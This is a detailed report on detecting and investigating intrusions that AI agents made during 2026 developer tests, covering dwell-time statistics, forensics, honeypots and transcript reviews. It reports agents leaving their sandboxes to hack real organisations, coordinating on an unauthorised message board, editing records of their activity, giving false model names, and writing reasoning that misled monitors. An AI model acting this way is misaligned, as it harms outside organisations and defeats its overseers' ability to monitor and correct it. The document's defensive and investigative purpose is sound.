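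### Which intrusions the figures leave out

Undiscovered intrusions have no recorded dwell time, so these statistics exclude them. This biases the figures downwards by an unknown amount, because the intrusions that are hardest to notice are the most likely to be missing.

Mandiant's clients are also a selected group, because they had noticed something or been told about it, and they could pay for an investigation. The owner of an old hobby wiki is unlikely to hire a response firm. An intrusion like the one at Services Australia, with no sign of access to personal information, would probably fall below the threshold of serious harm and so be missing from the Australian statistics.

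Ransomware shortens industry medians because its operators announce themselves to get paid, but the effect is small in Mandiant's data. Ransomware accounted for 13% of the 2025 investigations, and its median dwell time was 9 days. Without those cases, the share of intrusions discovered within a week falls from 41.5% to 40.5%, and the share that took more than 30 days rises from 38.3% to 40.8%. Attackers also announced themselves in 10% of the remaining cases, since thieves who threaten to publish stolen data have the same reason to make contact. Even so, leaving out every intruder who made a demand would not raise the overall median from two weeks to several months.

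### How an agent differs from a human intruder

Human intruders often come back, and each return is another chance for someone to notice them. The attackers in the REDCap campaign were still setting up new ways to collect email more than a year after they got in, according to CUIMC. A test agent, by contrast, may get what its task requires within minutes and leave nothing running, and after that the only evidence is in old logs and changed files. IBM's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach* (2026) similarly notes that when criminals use AI, faster attacks leave a company less time to detect and contain them.

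The term "dwell time" is also misleading for short visits. Mandiant's definition assumes that the attacker is present until detection, which is roughly true of a spy with a hidden way back in. An agent could spend ten minutes in a system and still have a dwell time of three months. The organisation would be unaware of the intrusion throughout that period, but would remain exposed after the agent left only if the agent took credentials that still work.

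Agents make no demands, so victims cannot rely on the attacker to tell them about an intrusion, but the developer can. Mandiant would presumably class the developer's notice as coming from an outside body. The police, a more usual outside body, have to learn of a break-in from some other case or source, while the developer already has a transcript of it and only has to read it. In principle, this should make outside notice much faster than 25 days, but in 2026 it was slower because the developers did not check their transcripts.

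Noisy activity can shorten the time an intrusion goes unnoticed. The agents at Hugging Face left thousands of log entries, and one of Anthropic's models scanned thousands of systems. A careful spy would avoid both. But noise helps only if someone is monitoring for it. Servers on the public internet receive automated scans all the time, so the owners of the scanned systems may have seen nothing unusual. An agent may also try to hide what it did. The one in AISI's test edited its earlier activity when someone challenged it.

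How fast and noisily an agent acts mainly affects the chance of catching it during the intrusion. Discovery afterwards depends more on which records survive and whether anyone has a reason to read them.

### A worked example with invented values

A simple model can represent those two chances separately. Its values are invented, because nobody has measured them for agents. Suppose an organisation has a probability p = 0.1 of detecting an intrusion during the run. If it misses the intrusion, it may still discover it later in its logs, at a constant rate r = 0.005 a day, or about one in 200 of the remaining undiscovered intrusions each day. The logs last R days, after which the organisation can no longer discover the intrusion.

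The probability of missing the intrusion during the run is 1 − p. The probability that it then stays unknown until the logs run out is e^(−rR), since a constant daily rate makes the number of unknown intrusions shrink exponentially. Multiplying the two gives the share that nobody ever finds. The rest is the share ever found, F:

F = 1 − (1 − p)e^(−rR)

The median dwell time of the found intrusions is the day t by which half of F has come to light. Setting 1 − (1 − p)e^(−rt) equal to F/2 and solving for t gives:

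t = (1/r) × ln[(1 − p) / (1 − F/2)]

This holds if F/2 is larger than p. Otherwise the organisation catches at least half of the found intrusions during the run, and the median is zero.

| | Logs last 90 days | Logs last 365 days | Logs last for ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found during the run | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Found later | 33% | 75% | 90% |
| Never found | 57% | 15% | 0% |
| **Median dwell time of those found** | 27 days | 90 days | 118 days |

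An organisation that extends its logs from 90 days to a year finds about twice as many intrusions (85% instead of 43%), but its median dwell time more than triples. The median rises because the organisation now finds old intrusions that it would otherwise have missed, but someone who saw only the medians would conclude that its security had got worse. The median for all intrusions, shown in the last column, is 118 days, more than four times what the organisation with 90-day logs would report.

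Other improvements affect the median differently. If better live monitoring raises p to 0.3 while the logs still last 90 days, the organisation finds 55% of intrusions, most of them during the run, so the median drops to zero. If it instead reviews its logs more diligently, doubling r to 0.01, the share found rises from 43% to 63%, but the median rises only from 27 days to 28. A reported median can therefore rise, fall or stay about the same as detection improves, and it is of little use without an estimate of the share found.

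The same ambiguity affects the real figures. In *M-Trends 2026*, Kutscher (2026), who heads Mandiant's consulting business, writes that the rise from 11 to 14 days "likely reflects growing sophistication" among attackers. That may be right, but spy groups also doubled their share of the groups that Mandiant encountered, from 8% to 16%. This could mean either that there was more spying in 2025 or that investigators found more of it. If investigators found more of it, part of the rise in days would reflect better detection.

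The model's weakest assumption is that the discovery rate, r, is constant. Anthropic's discoveries, for example, all came within about a day, after months without any. For intrusions by agents, r is probably close to zero most of the time and very high for a few days after a public disclosure. The dwell time then depends mostly on how long before the disclosure the intrusion happened, and very little on the victim's defences.

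The model also assumes one set of records, whereas an agent's intrusion leaves two, the developer's transcript and the affected organisation's logs. If the organisation has deleted its logs but the developer still has the transcript, the organisation can learn that an intrusion occurred but can't check what the agent took. Human intruders already cause this problem. The executive edition of the same study, Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), gives an average dwell time of 393 days for cases involving BRICKSTORM, a program that spies use to keep access to a network. It describes 90 days as the standard retention period for logs, so in a typical case the record of how the attackers got in had disappeared long before anyone looked. Mandiant warns that an organisation without proof may have to assume the worst and disclose a theft that never happened.

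The 2026 cases came close to this limit or passed it. If Services Australia had kept its logs for only 90 days, it would have lost those from the first day of the intrusion six days after its staff read OpenAI's email. Anthropic sent its notices on 27 July. With the same 90-day retention, the organisation affected in April would already have lost its logs from the first day, unless the intrusion began in the last three days of that month.

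### The 2026 cases beside the industry figures

Hugging Face discovered its intrusion within 5 days, faster than Mandiant's median of 9 days for organisations that discover an intrusion themselves. The other two organisations learned of theirs from the developer after about three months, more than three times the 25-day median for organisations notified by an outside party. Those times are closer to the 122 days for intrusions by spies and false employees, although there is no sign that these agents were trying to stay hidden for months.

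Other intervals from 2026 are not comparable because they measure different things. AISI's three days and the 67 or more days in the cryptocurrency case are how long the developer took to discover the incident. The wiki's moderator took one to five weeks to react, but mostly to misuse rather than intrusion.

Three dwell times are too few to estimate a median. If they were a random sample, there would be only a 75% chance that the true median for agents lay between the shortest (a few days) and the longest (about three months or more), because all three have a one-in-eight chance of falling below the median and the same chance of falling above it. The sample also does not show that agents go unnoticed for longer than human intruders. If agents' intrusions followed Mandiant's distribution, there would be about a one-in-three chance that at least two of three randomly chosen intrusions took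 more than 30 days to discover.

The sample is also not random. One of the three cases was included because it was Anthropic's earliest, so it probably went unnoticed the longest as well. All three came to light during or after the same burst of attention in July, so they are not independent. The sample also omits many other intrusions. According to Information Age, OpenAI's agents got into at least five Australian government websites and dozens of other institutions around the world. Most of those intrusions have no published dates that could be used to calculate dwell time.

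An intrusion cannot have gone unnoticed for longer than the time since it began, which also limits the dwell times of recent cases. By early December 2026, an intrusion that began on 19 June could have gone unnoticed for at most 169 days. If an agent's intrusion from that June stays hidden for as long as the one at UNMC, it will come to light in late 2028. The average dwell time for the 2026 cases will therefore probably rise as more of them surface, even if developers get faster at finding new ones.

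The three cases can still help anyone choosing how far back to search. A search of the previous 14 days, Mandiant's median, would have missed the intrusions at Services Australia and at the company that Anthropic's agent reached in April. It would also miss the start of about half of the human intrusions in Mandiant's sample. The upper end of the distribution is a better guide than the median, because a search of the previous six months would cover all three cases and 88% of Mandiant's.

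## Investigating an intrusion at the affected organisation

Investigators can search back six months only if the organisation has records that old, and it can lose some of its best evidence in the first hour of its response. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) covers this work in two guides. Its *Guide to Integrating Forensic Techniques into Incident Response* (2006) divides an investigation into collecting data, examining it, analysing it and reporting the results. Its *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (2025) recommends that investigators record their own actions and preserve the integrity and origin of the data they collect. Neither guide is about AI agents, but the first steps are the same for any intruder, because an organisation that has just noticed one doesn't yet know what kind it is.

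### Preserving evidence before cleaning up

The first signal may be an alert, a login that nobody recognises, a sudden load on a server or an email from a stranger. Whoever notices it should write down what they saw and when, and find out whether the intruder is still active. An email reporting an intrusion may be a fraud, so staff should look up the sender's organisation independently and reply through a published address. They can start protecting the logs while they wait for an answer.

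Evidence disappears at different speeds. NIST's forensic guide recommends recording open network connections and login sessions first, then copying the contents of memory and noting which programs are running and which files they have open. Almost all of this is lost when the machine is switched off. Files on disk last longer, and backups usually last longest. Cloud systems often run programs in temporary containers, whose files and local logs disappear when the job ends. Other logs are typically deleted after a set period, so suspending automatic deletion is among the most urgent steps, and it takes only minutes.

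If the intruder is still active, stopping the damage takes priority over making a perfect copy of the evidence, because an agent can spread as quickly as those at Hugging Face did. A reasonable compromise is to disconnect the machine from the network but leave it running, which loses the open connections but preserves the memory. Investigators then copy the memory and disk and compute a hash of each copy, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data. They analyse a duplicate and keep the first copy untouched.

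Small organisations often wipe a compromised machine too early because they want their website back. They can instead rebuild on a new disk and keep the old one, even if they have nobody who can analyse it yet. US law can also be a reason to keep the disk. According to ComplexDiscovery, an organisation that can reasonably expect litigation may have to preserve relevant logs, and a court can act if the organisation loses them by failing to take reasonable steps.

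### Setting the clocks and building a timeline

Clocks drift, and some machines log local time while others use Coordinated Universal Time (UTC). In June, 8 a.m. on the 20th in Canberra is 10 p.m. on the 19th in UTC, so merging two logs without converting the times can put an event on the wrong day. Investigators should compare each machine's clock with a reliable reference, record the difference and correct for it in the timeline, leaving the original logs unchanged.

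Small clock errors matter more when the intruder is fast. In a US government case described below, agents sent nine unusual requests in the 40 seconds before a hacking attempt. If one machine had logged the requests and another the attempt, and their clocks differed by a minute, the attempt could appear to come before the requests.

The timeline can be a spreadsheet with one line per event, giving the corrected time, the source log, the account and address involved, the action and its result. The easiest way to build it is to start with the most certain event and search every other log for the same address, account or file. Each match gives new addresses, accounts or files to search for. The intrusion may have begun before the earliest event found this way, because earlier records may not have survived.

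Successful logins need as much attention as failed ones. Kenneth DeGraff, a software developer who traced agents across the web, told Fortune that the agents were collecting and reusing access keys that people had accidentally left exposed online. An intruder with a valid key doesn't have to guess a password, and the login looks normal unless someone asks the key's owner about it.

### Establishing what the intruder read, changed or took

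A log entry may record an attack that failed. Web server logs usually give the result and size of each response, so a short error page suggests that the intruder got nothing, while a large response suggests that they obtained data. It is easier to find what the intruder changed if there is a backup from before the earliest known activity to compare with the current files. It is harder to find what they read, because many databases don't record who has looked at a row unless someone has turned that feature on.

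It helps to classify access to each system and data set as confirmed, ruled out or unknown. Summaries tend to leave out the unknowns and report "no evidence of access", which may mean either that complete logs show no access or that there are no logs. The University of Nebraska Medical Center was close to the second situation and chose to notify people anyway, whereas an organisation that took missing logs to mean no access would have notified nobody.

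Removing an intruder's access works best in one coordinated step, because an intruder with even one working credential can use it to obtain others. The organisation closes the original weakness, revokes every credential the intruder could have seen and replaces the affected machines. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, lists replacing credentials in bulk and replacing machines instead of repairing them among the measures that worked at Hugging Face.

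A dated list of revoked credentials is worth keeping because it can help identify the source of an intrusion. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that the link to OpenAI emerged when OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials that Hugging Face had already revoked.

### How Hugging Face reconstructed its intrusion

Hugging Face's log of the attack was unusually complete but too long to read manually. At one minute per entry, the roughly 17,600 actions in its later timeline would take one person more than seven working weeks. The company instead used its own AI agents to put events in order, list the credentials the intruder had touched, extract traces to search for elsewhere and separate real damage from decoy activity. It says this took hours instead of the usual days.

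Hugging Face first tried leading commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the analysis because it involved submitting large numbers of real attack commands, and the filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that anybody can download and run, on its own machines. This also kept the stolen credentials in the log from leaving the company. Hugging Face advises others to choose and test such a model before an incident. A small organisation may not have the hardware, but its log will usually be much smaller too.

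The first reconstruction was fast, but Hugging Face published its detailed timeline on 27 July, two weeks after the last recorded action. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* reports that the timeline groups the actions into 6,280 clusters, with times to the minute and commands quoted verbatim, and that most of the activity fell within a single day. The company's first notice gives no error rate for the AI analysis. Anyone copying the method should check important findings against the original log lines, since a language model can misread an entry or invent a connection between two events.

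Hugging Face concluded early that it was dealing with an agent. Its notice describes many thousands of actions across a swarm of short-lived sandboxes, and Forrester, a research and consulting firm, attributes the conclusion to this scale and to the operational decisions the models made. The logs could not show how the agents organised themselves, which emerged only from an investigation inside OpenAI. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that the agents had used an unauthorised shared message board to coordinate the attack.

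The data the intruder took was a better clue to its purpose. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quotes Hugging Face's technical report as saying that the only customer assets accessed were solutions to two hacking benchmarks, stored in five datasets. These benchmarks test AI systems, so an ordinary thief would have little use for the solutions.

### Signs that the intruder was an agent

The most telling sign of an agent is a series of quick requests in which each one is a sensible response to the last error message. A person also reacts to what a server returns but needs time to read and type, while an ordinary attack script is fast but mostly follows a fixed routine. Agents may also run many attempts in parallel and repeat actions that have already failed. The Cloud Security Alliance adds "hallucinated log artifacts", which are traces of things that the model made up.

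Another sign of an agent is effort out of proportion to the value of the data. On 6 March 2026, an intruder that was probably an agent tried three increasingly elaborate methods to obtain Thai drug-enforcement statistics. Other likely agents attacked a Canadian archive while looking for divorce records from 1905 to 1911. A criminal would rarely go to that much trouble for either.

Agents sometimes leave behind text that can help identify their task. A message on the German wiki, dated 21 June, asked for exact Australian prescription figures and for ways to retrieve them. An administrator later deleted it, but *Rogue Agents Investigation* (Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues, 2026) used a surviving copy to work out the agent's task. Site owners should therefore copy strange posts, with their times and addresses, before removing them.

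All of these signs produce false alarms. Companies that collect text for AI send large networks of bots, often disguised as human visitors, to library websites. These bots can overload a server without trying to break in. Criminals also use agents, so even correctly identifying an intruder as an agent doesn't show that it came from a developer's test.

### Decoy servers built to attract agents

The best measurements come from honeypots, which are decoy systems with no legitimate users, so any visitor is suspect. Reworr and Volkov (2024), in *LLM Agent Honeypot*, put decoy servers with remote login on ten internet addresses in various countries. They hid instructions for language models in the login message, in files and in the output of common commands. An ordinary script would ignore an instruction to run a particular command, but an agent might obey it. To exclude people who obeyed out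 of curiosity, they also measured response times, since their own test agents typically replied within 1.7 seconds.

In about three months, the servers recorded 8,130,731 hacking attempts and eight possible agents. At least one of the eight was probably a person, since its commands often came more than ten seconds apart. Speed alone would not have distinguished agents from ordinary bots, most of which also responded in under 1.7 seconds. By June 2026, Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot* page listed totals of 16,629,593 interactions and 14 possible agents, only three of which had passed both tests.

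Such low numbers make false alarms a serious problem. A test that wrongly flagged one attempt in 10,000, which would be very good for a security alert, would have raised about 813 false alarms over the first three months. Even if it had caught all eight possible agents, only about 1% of its alerts would have been correct. An organisation will get far better results by looking for these signs in an intrusion it has already confirmed than in all its traffic.

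The totals are also a poor estimate of how many agents there are. The decoys could detect only agents that obeyed the hidden instructions, which newer models increasingly resist. The agents behind many of the 2026 cases were looking for particular statistics and had no reason to visit an unknown server.

In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) tried to go further and identify which model was attacking. Their decoys offered access keys as bait but, before releasing the keys, asked the visitor to name its model and write a few short texts, such as a risk assessment. If the agent gave a plausible model name, the method accepted it; otherwise, it compared the agent's writing with samples from known models. The researchers tested 15 models in three common harnesses, and one of those models also in a fourth. A harness is the software that gives a model its tools and executes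 its commands.

The method identified the right model in 90% to 92% of runs on the two decoys that collected both names and writing. Most of the accuracy came from the names. With writing alone, the method was right in 36% to 54% of runs, depending on the decoy and on how familiar the task and harness were. Guessing among 15 models would be right about 7% of the time.

The names are easy to fake. When told to give a false name, agents running on six models did so in 92% of runs, and the accuracy of the combined method fell from 95% to 8%. Accuracy using writing style fell only from 81% to 77%, although the classifier already had samples from the same models, harnesses and task.

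Agents also gave at least one false name in 32% of ordinary runs, in which they had no instruction to lie. The false name was usually that of a retired model. On one decoy, 13 of the 15 models at some point called themselves Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an old Anthropic model, though none of them was that model. One run of Grok 4.6 used 69 different strings as its name. Investigators should therefore treat a model's name in a log as a lead at most.

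These were laboratory runs, and an organisation has to install such a decoy before the intruder arrives. Without one, it has only its usual records to examine. Pasquini and colleagues mention an earlier method, Trace, that identified the model's family from the commands it had typed. Trace was right in 98% of sessions, but it chose among only seven models in a single scenario. Nobody would have samples of commands from an unreleased model of the kind that attacked Hugging Face.

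### What outside researchers found in public records

Some intrusion attempts left public traces on a third party's website. The service urlquery.net opens links that users submit and publishes a report on each one. Agents used it to reach sites they could not reach directly. In *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) identify about 30,000 scans in the service's public reports that may have come from agents, dating from November 2025 to September 2026. The evidence that agents were responsible is stronger from 6 March 2026 onwards.

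The researchers, most of them from the AI oversight group Transluce and the security company Corridor, identified attempts to hack three public data providers. The targets were the University of New Mexico's digital library on 25 and 26 May, the statistics site Data USA on 28 May, and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare on 20 and 21 June. In each case, an agent was apparently looking up ordinary data, failed to get it by normal means, and then tried a few attacks. The researchers saw no sign that any of the attacks succeeded. But they could see only public scans, and an agent could have submitted private ones or used another route.

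The researchers attributed the Data USA and Australian attempts to the agents from the German wiki, which OpenAI had confirmed as its own, because the targets, methods and timing matched. They did not directly link the New Mexico case to those agents. *Report reveals yet more cases of OpenAI's 'rogue AI' agents hacking websites* (Nolan, 2026) described the matching agents as the ones that attacked Hugging Face, but the researchers' report identifies them as the wiki agents. An affected organisation that relied on the news story would have asked OpenAI about the wrong incident.

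Majid and colleagues, from the firm Asymmetric Security, spent 48 hours investigating the same activity using only public data. They found that agents had reached test versions of several sites, including those of Data USA and the Australian institute, and that some of the agents' requests had returned data. As far as the team knew, all the returned data was already public. But the team could not rule out access to sensitive data, because some of the agents' methods left records that had since disappeared or that outsiders could not access.

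*AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites*, a follow-up by Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026), gives the clearest example of graded confidence. On 17 June, agents sent more than 200,000 requests to a US Department of Education site through a Portuguese web archive, including one crude and unsuccessful hacking attempt. The requests matched a question in DeepSearchQA, a public Google benchmark that tests how well a model finds obscure facts. More than 10,000 of the requests carried a tag beginning with "oai", and 99.6% of those tagged requests fitted that question.

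The evidence in the Canadian case was weaker. The same archive had recorded 899 requests to Library and Archives Canada, including 13 attacks that apparently failed. The methods resembled those in the other cases, but the researchers declined to attribute the attempts to OpenAI with confidence.

The researchers told the Department of Education on 25 September, 100 days after the requests, when any logs of them kept for only 90 days would already have been deleted. A department spokesperson said it had observed no impact on its services. That doesn't establish whether anyone obtained data, though the researchers found no access to anything that wasn't public.

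More sites will probably turn up. *Researcher links 16,000 scans of a UN statistics portal to OpenAI agents* (Riley, 2026) reported another case in late September. Sydney Von Arx, whose group exposed the wiki case, counted credible traces on 23 previously unreported sites but told Satter and Seetharaman of Reuters, "We have no idea how much is out there."

### Where attribution stops

Requests sent through an intermediary reach the target from the intermediary's address, so the Department of Education would presumably have seen the address of a web archive in Portugal in its logs. An affected organisation can seldom trace such an entry to a developer without outside help.

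| Trace | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Internet address | The host or service that sent the request | Who was using it |
| Cloud account | A customer whom the host can identify | Whether an intruder had taken over the account |
| Declared name or tag | A lead | Whether it is true |
| Writing style or commands | Possibly the model | Who was running it |
| Match with a benchmark question | That an AI test or training task is likely | Which developer set it |
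| Credentials also found in a developer's records | The developer | What else its agents did |

Identifying the model does not show who ran it. AISI was running other organisations' models, and any paying customer can do the same. The benchmark behind the Department of Education requests is public, so many developers could have sent requests that match it. The "oai" tags are some evidence that OpenAI ran the model, though anyone could have typed them. Together with the similarity to cases OpenAI had confirmed, they make a reasonable case that it did, and OpenAI's transcripts could settle the question.

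A small organisation may not even have an IP address to start from, because its website runs on a shared server whose logs belong to the hosting company, or because the logs have expired. It then has to rely on others to tell it what happened, and should ask them for the underlying records, such as the times, IP addresses and files involved.

### Whom to contact, and what to record as unknown

The organisation should first contact its own hosting company, because that company's logs may be about to expire. It should then contact the host behind the attacking address, urgently if the attack is continuing or if stolen data is on that host's servers. A useful message gives exact times in UTC and asks the host to stop the activity, preserve its records and forward a message to the customer. Hosts will rarely reveal the customer's name to a private party without a legal order.

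Police can obtain such an order. It makes sense for the organisation to report to them once it has evidence of unauthorised access, stolen credentials or altered data, even before it knows whether the intruder was a person. Reporting early also protects evidence, because US federal law requires a provider to preserve existing records for 90 days when a government body asks, and for another 90 if the body renews the request.

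A national cyber agency, such as the UK's National Cyber Security Centre or the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, is the better first contact if an essential service is at risk or the organisation lacks the skills to investigate. It may also have similar reports from other victims, which matters when one developer's agents have reached dozens of sites. Legal deadlines for notification can start running during the investigation.

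If the traces point to a developer, the organisation should write to the developer's security team without waiting for proof, and ask it to preserve and search its transcripts. The organisation should not rely on the developer to make contact first. According to Satter and Seetharaman, agents allegedly used the University of Toronto's link-shortening service, but the university heard from OpenAI only after Reuters had published a story about it.

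The final report should list each open question, the record that could answer it, and who holds that record. "We don't know whether the intruder downloaded the customer table, because the database did not log reads" is more useful than "no evidence of a download". If an AI developer gets in touch six months later, its agent's transcript may contain the answer, and the organisation will know what to ask for.

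## Searching the developer's own records

A developer can find an intrusion through live alerts on its agents' network traffic and behaviour, or by searching stored transcripts afterwards. An alert can stop an agent before it does more damage, but only in runs that somebody thought to monitor. A transcript search comes too late for that, but it can cover every run whose transcript survives, and staff can repeat it when they learn of a new kind of intrusion.

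### Live alerts

Network alerts work best in a test environment that is meant to be sealed off. When agents are allowed to use the internet, behavioural alerts become more useful. These alerts usually rely on another AI model that reads the agent's commands and flags suspicious ones, whatever route the traffic takes.

Behavioural alerts work badly when hacking is the agent's task. Anthropic tested whether the classifiers on its released models would have stopped three of its intrusions. The classifiers would have ended every run almost at once, but only because they reacted to the instructions for the hacking exercise. When Anthropic scored the models' actions alone, the classifiers still flagged more than 40% of the turns in each transcript, including many from before the model reached the internet. Staff could not have used these alerts to tell when an agent had left the exercise. Irregular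 adds that most security tools protect an organisation from attackers, and few protect outsiders from the organisation's own agents.

Anthropic also tried a classifier from its coding product, which approves or refuses each action before it happens. It would have refused 66% of Mythos 5's actions, 55% of Opus 4.7's and only 7% of the internal research model's. In replays, Opus 4.7 generally stopped attacking the real company after a refusal, but Mythos 5 often tried something similar and was refused again. Ending the run is therefore safer than refusing single actions.

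Anthropic has since built monitors that halt a run when the agent probes its sandbox or unexpectedly reaches the internet. In tests, they reliably caught the behaviour seen in the intrusions. That is encouraging, but Anthropic built the monitors after finding those intrusions, so it tested them on the kind of case it already had in mind.

An agent may keep running long after monitoring flags it. *AI: Frontier AI 'Incidents' go from a Trickle to a Flood* (Parekh, 2026) reports that on 20 September, an OpenAI agent found a way out of its sandbox. The company's monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes, but staff took two and a half hours to stop the training by hand. Stopping the training automatically would have saved far more time than detecting the escape faster.

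Developers can also check sessions soon after they end, which falls between live alerts and a retrospective review. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) describes a system that reads each finished session, including the agent's reasoning, and passes suspicious ones to people. This can't prevent an intrusion, but it could shorten the delay in discovery from months to days. OpenAI used the system for coding agents in its standard internal deployments, whereas most of the 2026 intrusions came from training and evaluation runs.

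### The reviews of 2026

Anthropic's July review relied on an agentic search, in which an AI agent decides where to look. The search was fast, but it missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Staff came across these transcripts in August while assembling material for METR, the nonprofit evaluator, and found a fourth intrusion in them. In January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had taken over a stranger's machine and read one person's personal information. Anthropic had taken at least six months to discover the intrusion.

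Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many evaluations unrelated to hacking. A simple scan for signs of internet access, such as public addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9%. Claude read those and found the same four intrusions and no others of similar or worse severity, though there may have been milder ones.

OpenAI's review is larger and still unfinished. It covers 50 petabytes of records, which would take one person about 66 million years to read, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Agent Review Costs Over $500K a Day* (2026). OpenAI is working back month by month, using AI to look for runs in which agents accessed and changed websites or used passwords and other credentials. The review costs more than $500,000 a day.

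| Review | Records searched | Method | Yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July | 141,006 cybersecurity evaluation runs | Agentic search | 3 intrusions |
| Anthropic, by September | About 481 million transcripts | Scan for internet access, then Claude reads 9.2 million | The same 3 and the one found in August |
| OpenAI, since the Hugging Face attack | 50 petabytes, reportedly billions of runs | AI searches month by month | Over 100 organisations notified by late September, 19 cases published by 16 October |

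BTW Media, a technology news site, warns against dividing the number of intrusions by Anthropic's 141,006 runs to get a failure rate, because the runs differ in model, task, configuration and date. Another reason for caution is that the count of runs with possible internet access was incomplete, since it left out the transcripts missed in July.

### Episodes, notices and confirmed intrusions

Axios reported on 26 September that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected model behaviour, many of them still unpublished. According to Parekh's account of the report, some came from red-teaming, in which staff deliberately try to make a model misbehave, while others happened in the real world. The episodes include hijacking websites, setting up messageboards and trying to evade monitors. The total therefore can't be used to estimate the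 number of intrusions or affected organisations.

The count of notified organisations is closer, but it includes some whose systems no agent broke into. In late September, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had used two websites of the US Securities and Exchange Commission in unexpected ways. *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (Huamani and Burke, 2026) reports that the only access OpenAI found was to public information, and that it found no use of the commission's credentials and no changes to its systems. A week later, OpenAI told the government of New South Wales that agents had accessed non-public historical data on bushfires without authorisation. This intrusion happened in June, and OpenAI found it on 29 September, at least 91 days later.

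An agent can also harm people without breaking into a system. In dozens of incidents, OpenAI's agents sent material from its internal systems to outside websites. The material included 53 images that ChatGPT users had uploaded. The people affected had good reason to want to know, but OpenAI said it could not notify them.

Several runs can attack one organisation, as four of Anthropic's did, and one run can affect many organisations. A useful report of a review would therefore give separate totals for runs searched, runs flagged, episodes that a person confirmed, intrusions and affected organisations.

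### Why rare intrusions produce so many false alarms

In an example with invented numbers, a developer has 1 billion stored runs, 200 of which contain an intrusion. An automatic filter catches 99% of the intrusions and wrongly flags 1 in 100,000 of the other runs. The filter finds 198 intrusions and raises about 10,000 false alarms, so fewer than 2% of its flags are correct.

In general, if n of N runs contain an intrusion, and the filter catches a share s of these and wrongly flags a share f of the rest, the share of flags that are correct is:

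sn / [sn + f(N − n)]

Because N is much larger than n, even a tiny f dominates the result. The developer needs another check, perhaps a stronger model that reads each flagged transcript in full. Suppose this check keeps 95% of the real intrusions and 1% of the false alarms.

| | Real intrusions | False alarms | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| All runs | 200 | – | – |
| After the filter | 198 | about 10,000 | 1.9% |
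| After the full reading | about 188 | about 100 | 65% |

If an investigator needs two hours per case, the 288 cases left after the full reading would take one person about 14 working weeks. Without that reading, one person would need about ten years to investigate all 10,198 flagged runs. The search misses 12 intrusions, two at the filter and about ten at the full reading.

The example assumes a precise filter. Anthropic's scan flagged 1.9% of transcripts, and a filter that flagged the same share here would pass about 19 million to the model that reads them. If that model wrongly kept 1% of these, about 190,000 false alarms would remain. To get down to 100, it could wrongly keep only about 1 in 190,000. A crude first filter is a sensible way to avoid missing cases, but the second step then has to provide nearly all of the accuracy.

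The calculation also assumes that the reading catches 95% of whatever the filter passes on. If the filter and the reading use similar models and see the agent's reasoning, the same misleading passage can cause errors in both. The reading is then more likely to miss an intrusion that the filter barely passed on than one that it clearly flagged.

Missed intrusions are hard to count. A random sample of a million unflagged runs would have only about a 0.2% chance of including one of the two intrusions that the filter lost. It is more practical to plant transcripts of known or invented intrusions and see how many the search returns. Anthropic's wide search returned all four known cases, but four are too few to show that little remains undiscovered, because a search that catches only half of all intrusions would return all four one time in 16.

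### After a hit

When a transcript appears to show an intrusion, staff should first stop the run, if it is still going, and any others with the same configuration. Anthropic did this in July before it had confirmed any harm. The damage may continue after the runs stop if a program the agent left behind is still running or stolen credentials still work.

The developer then needs to protect the transcript from routine deletion and editing, along with the agent's instructions, the test configuration and the egress log for the period. Without the configuration, the transcript may show that an agent reached a third party but not how, and the same route may have been open in other runs.

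Next, staff have to find out whether the target was real. They can compare its address with the list of machines built for the test, and look up who registered the domain or hosts the server. They should not log in with the credentials the agent found, since that would be a second intrusion. The contractor that built the scenario may be able to answer this in minutes.

The developer can then ask the affected organisation to compare times and addresses with its own logs. This shows which of the agent's attempts succeeded and may reveal activity missing from the transcript. Until the logs match, the case file should record that the evidence comes only from the developer. The developer need not wait for this comparison to send the first warning, because the organisation's logs may soon expire.

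When a search turns up one such run, the developer should also look for others with the same task, opening or target. In one of the Opus 4.7 runs, the model found accounts in the company's system with names such as "ctf@example.com", which Anthropic suspects other AI instances had left. The target's address is the best search term because it works for any model or task. A contractor should run the same search for its other customers.

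The last step is to rate severity based on what happened to the affected organisation. Researchers who study model behaviour may rank the same cases differently. Anthropic found the conduct of Mythos 5 the most worrying, but rated the Opus 4.7 intrusion as having the most serious impact. The company that Opus 4.7 attacked needs to know what it lost, and what the model believed makes little difference to the company. The severity rating should stay provisional until the comparison of logs is complete.

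### Checking the agent's own account

An agent's written reasoning can save investigators a great deal of time. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) gives the example of an agent whose reasoning revealed a plan to cheat an evaluation by skipping tests. But reasoning is also the part of a transcript most likely to mislead investigators.

Anthropic tested this with a monitor that reads transcripts after the fact. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions in the Mythos 5 run because the model kept writing that its surroundings were simulated. That was too few to have raised the alarm. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left the commands and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%. With the internal research model, however, the monitor flagged only passages in which the model acknowledged the harm, so removing the reasoning would have left nothing flagged. A developer should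 therefore run such a check both with and without the reasoning, and investigate if either version raises a flag.

Looking at results out of context also helps. Anthropic showed the results of Mythos 5's commands, one at a time, to separate copies of the model, which judged that 79% came from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly recognised evidence of real systems only three times.

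Questioning the model later is less reliable, because its answers can depend on who it is told will read them. In replays, Mythos 5 acknowledged possible real-world harm in 27% of its answers when the question came as a private note and in 13% otherwise.

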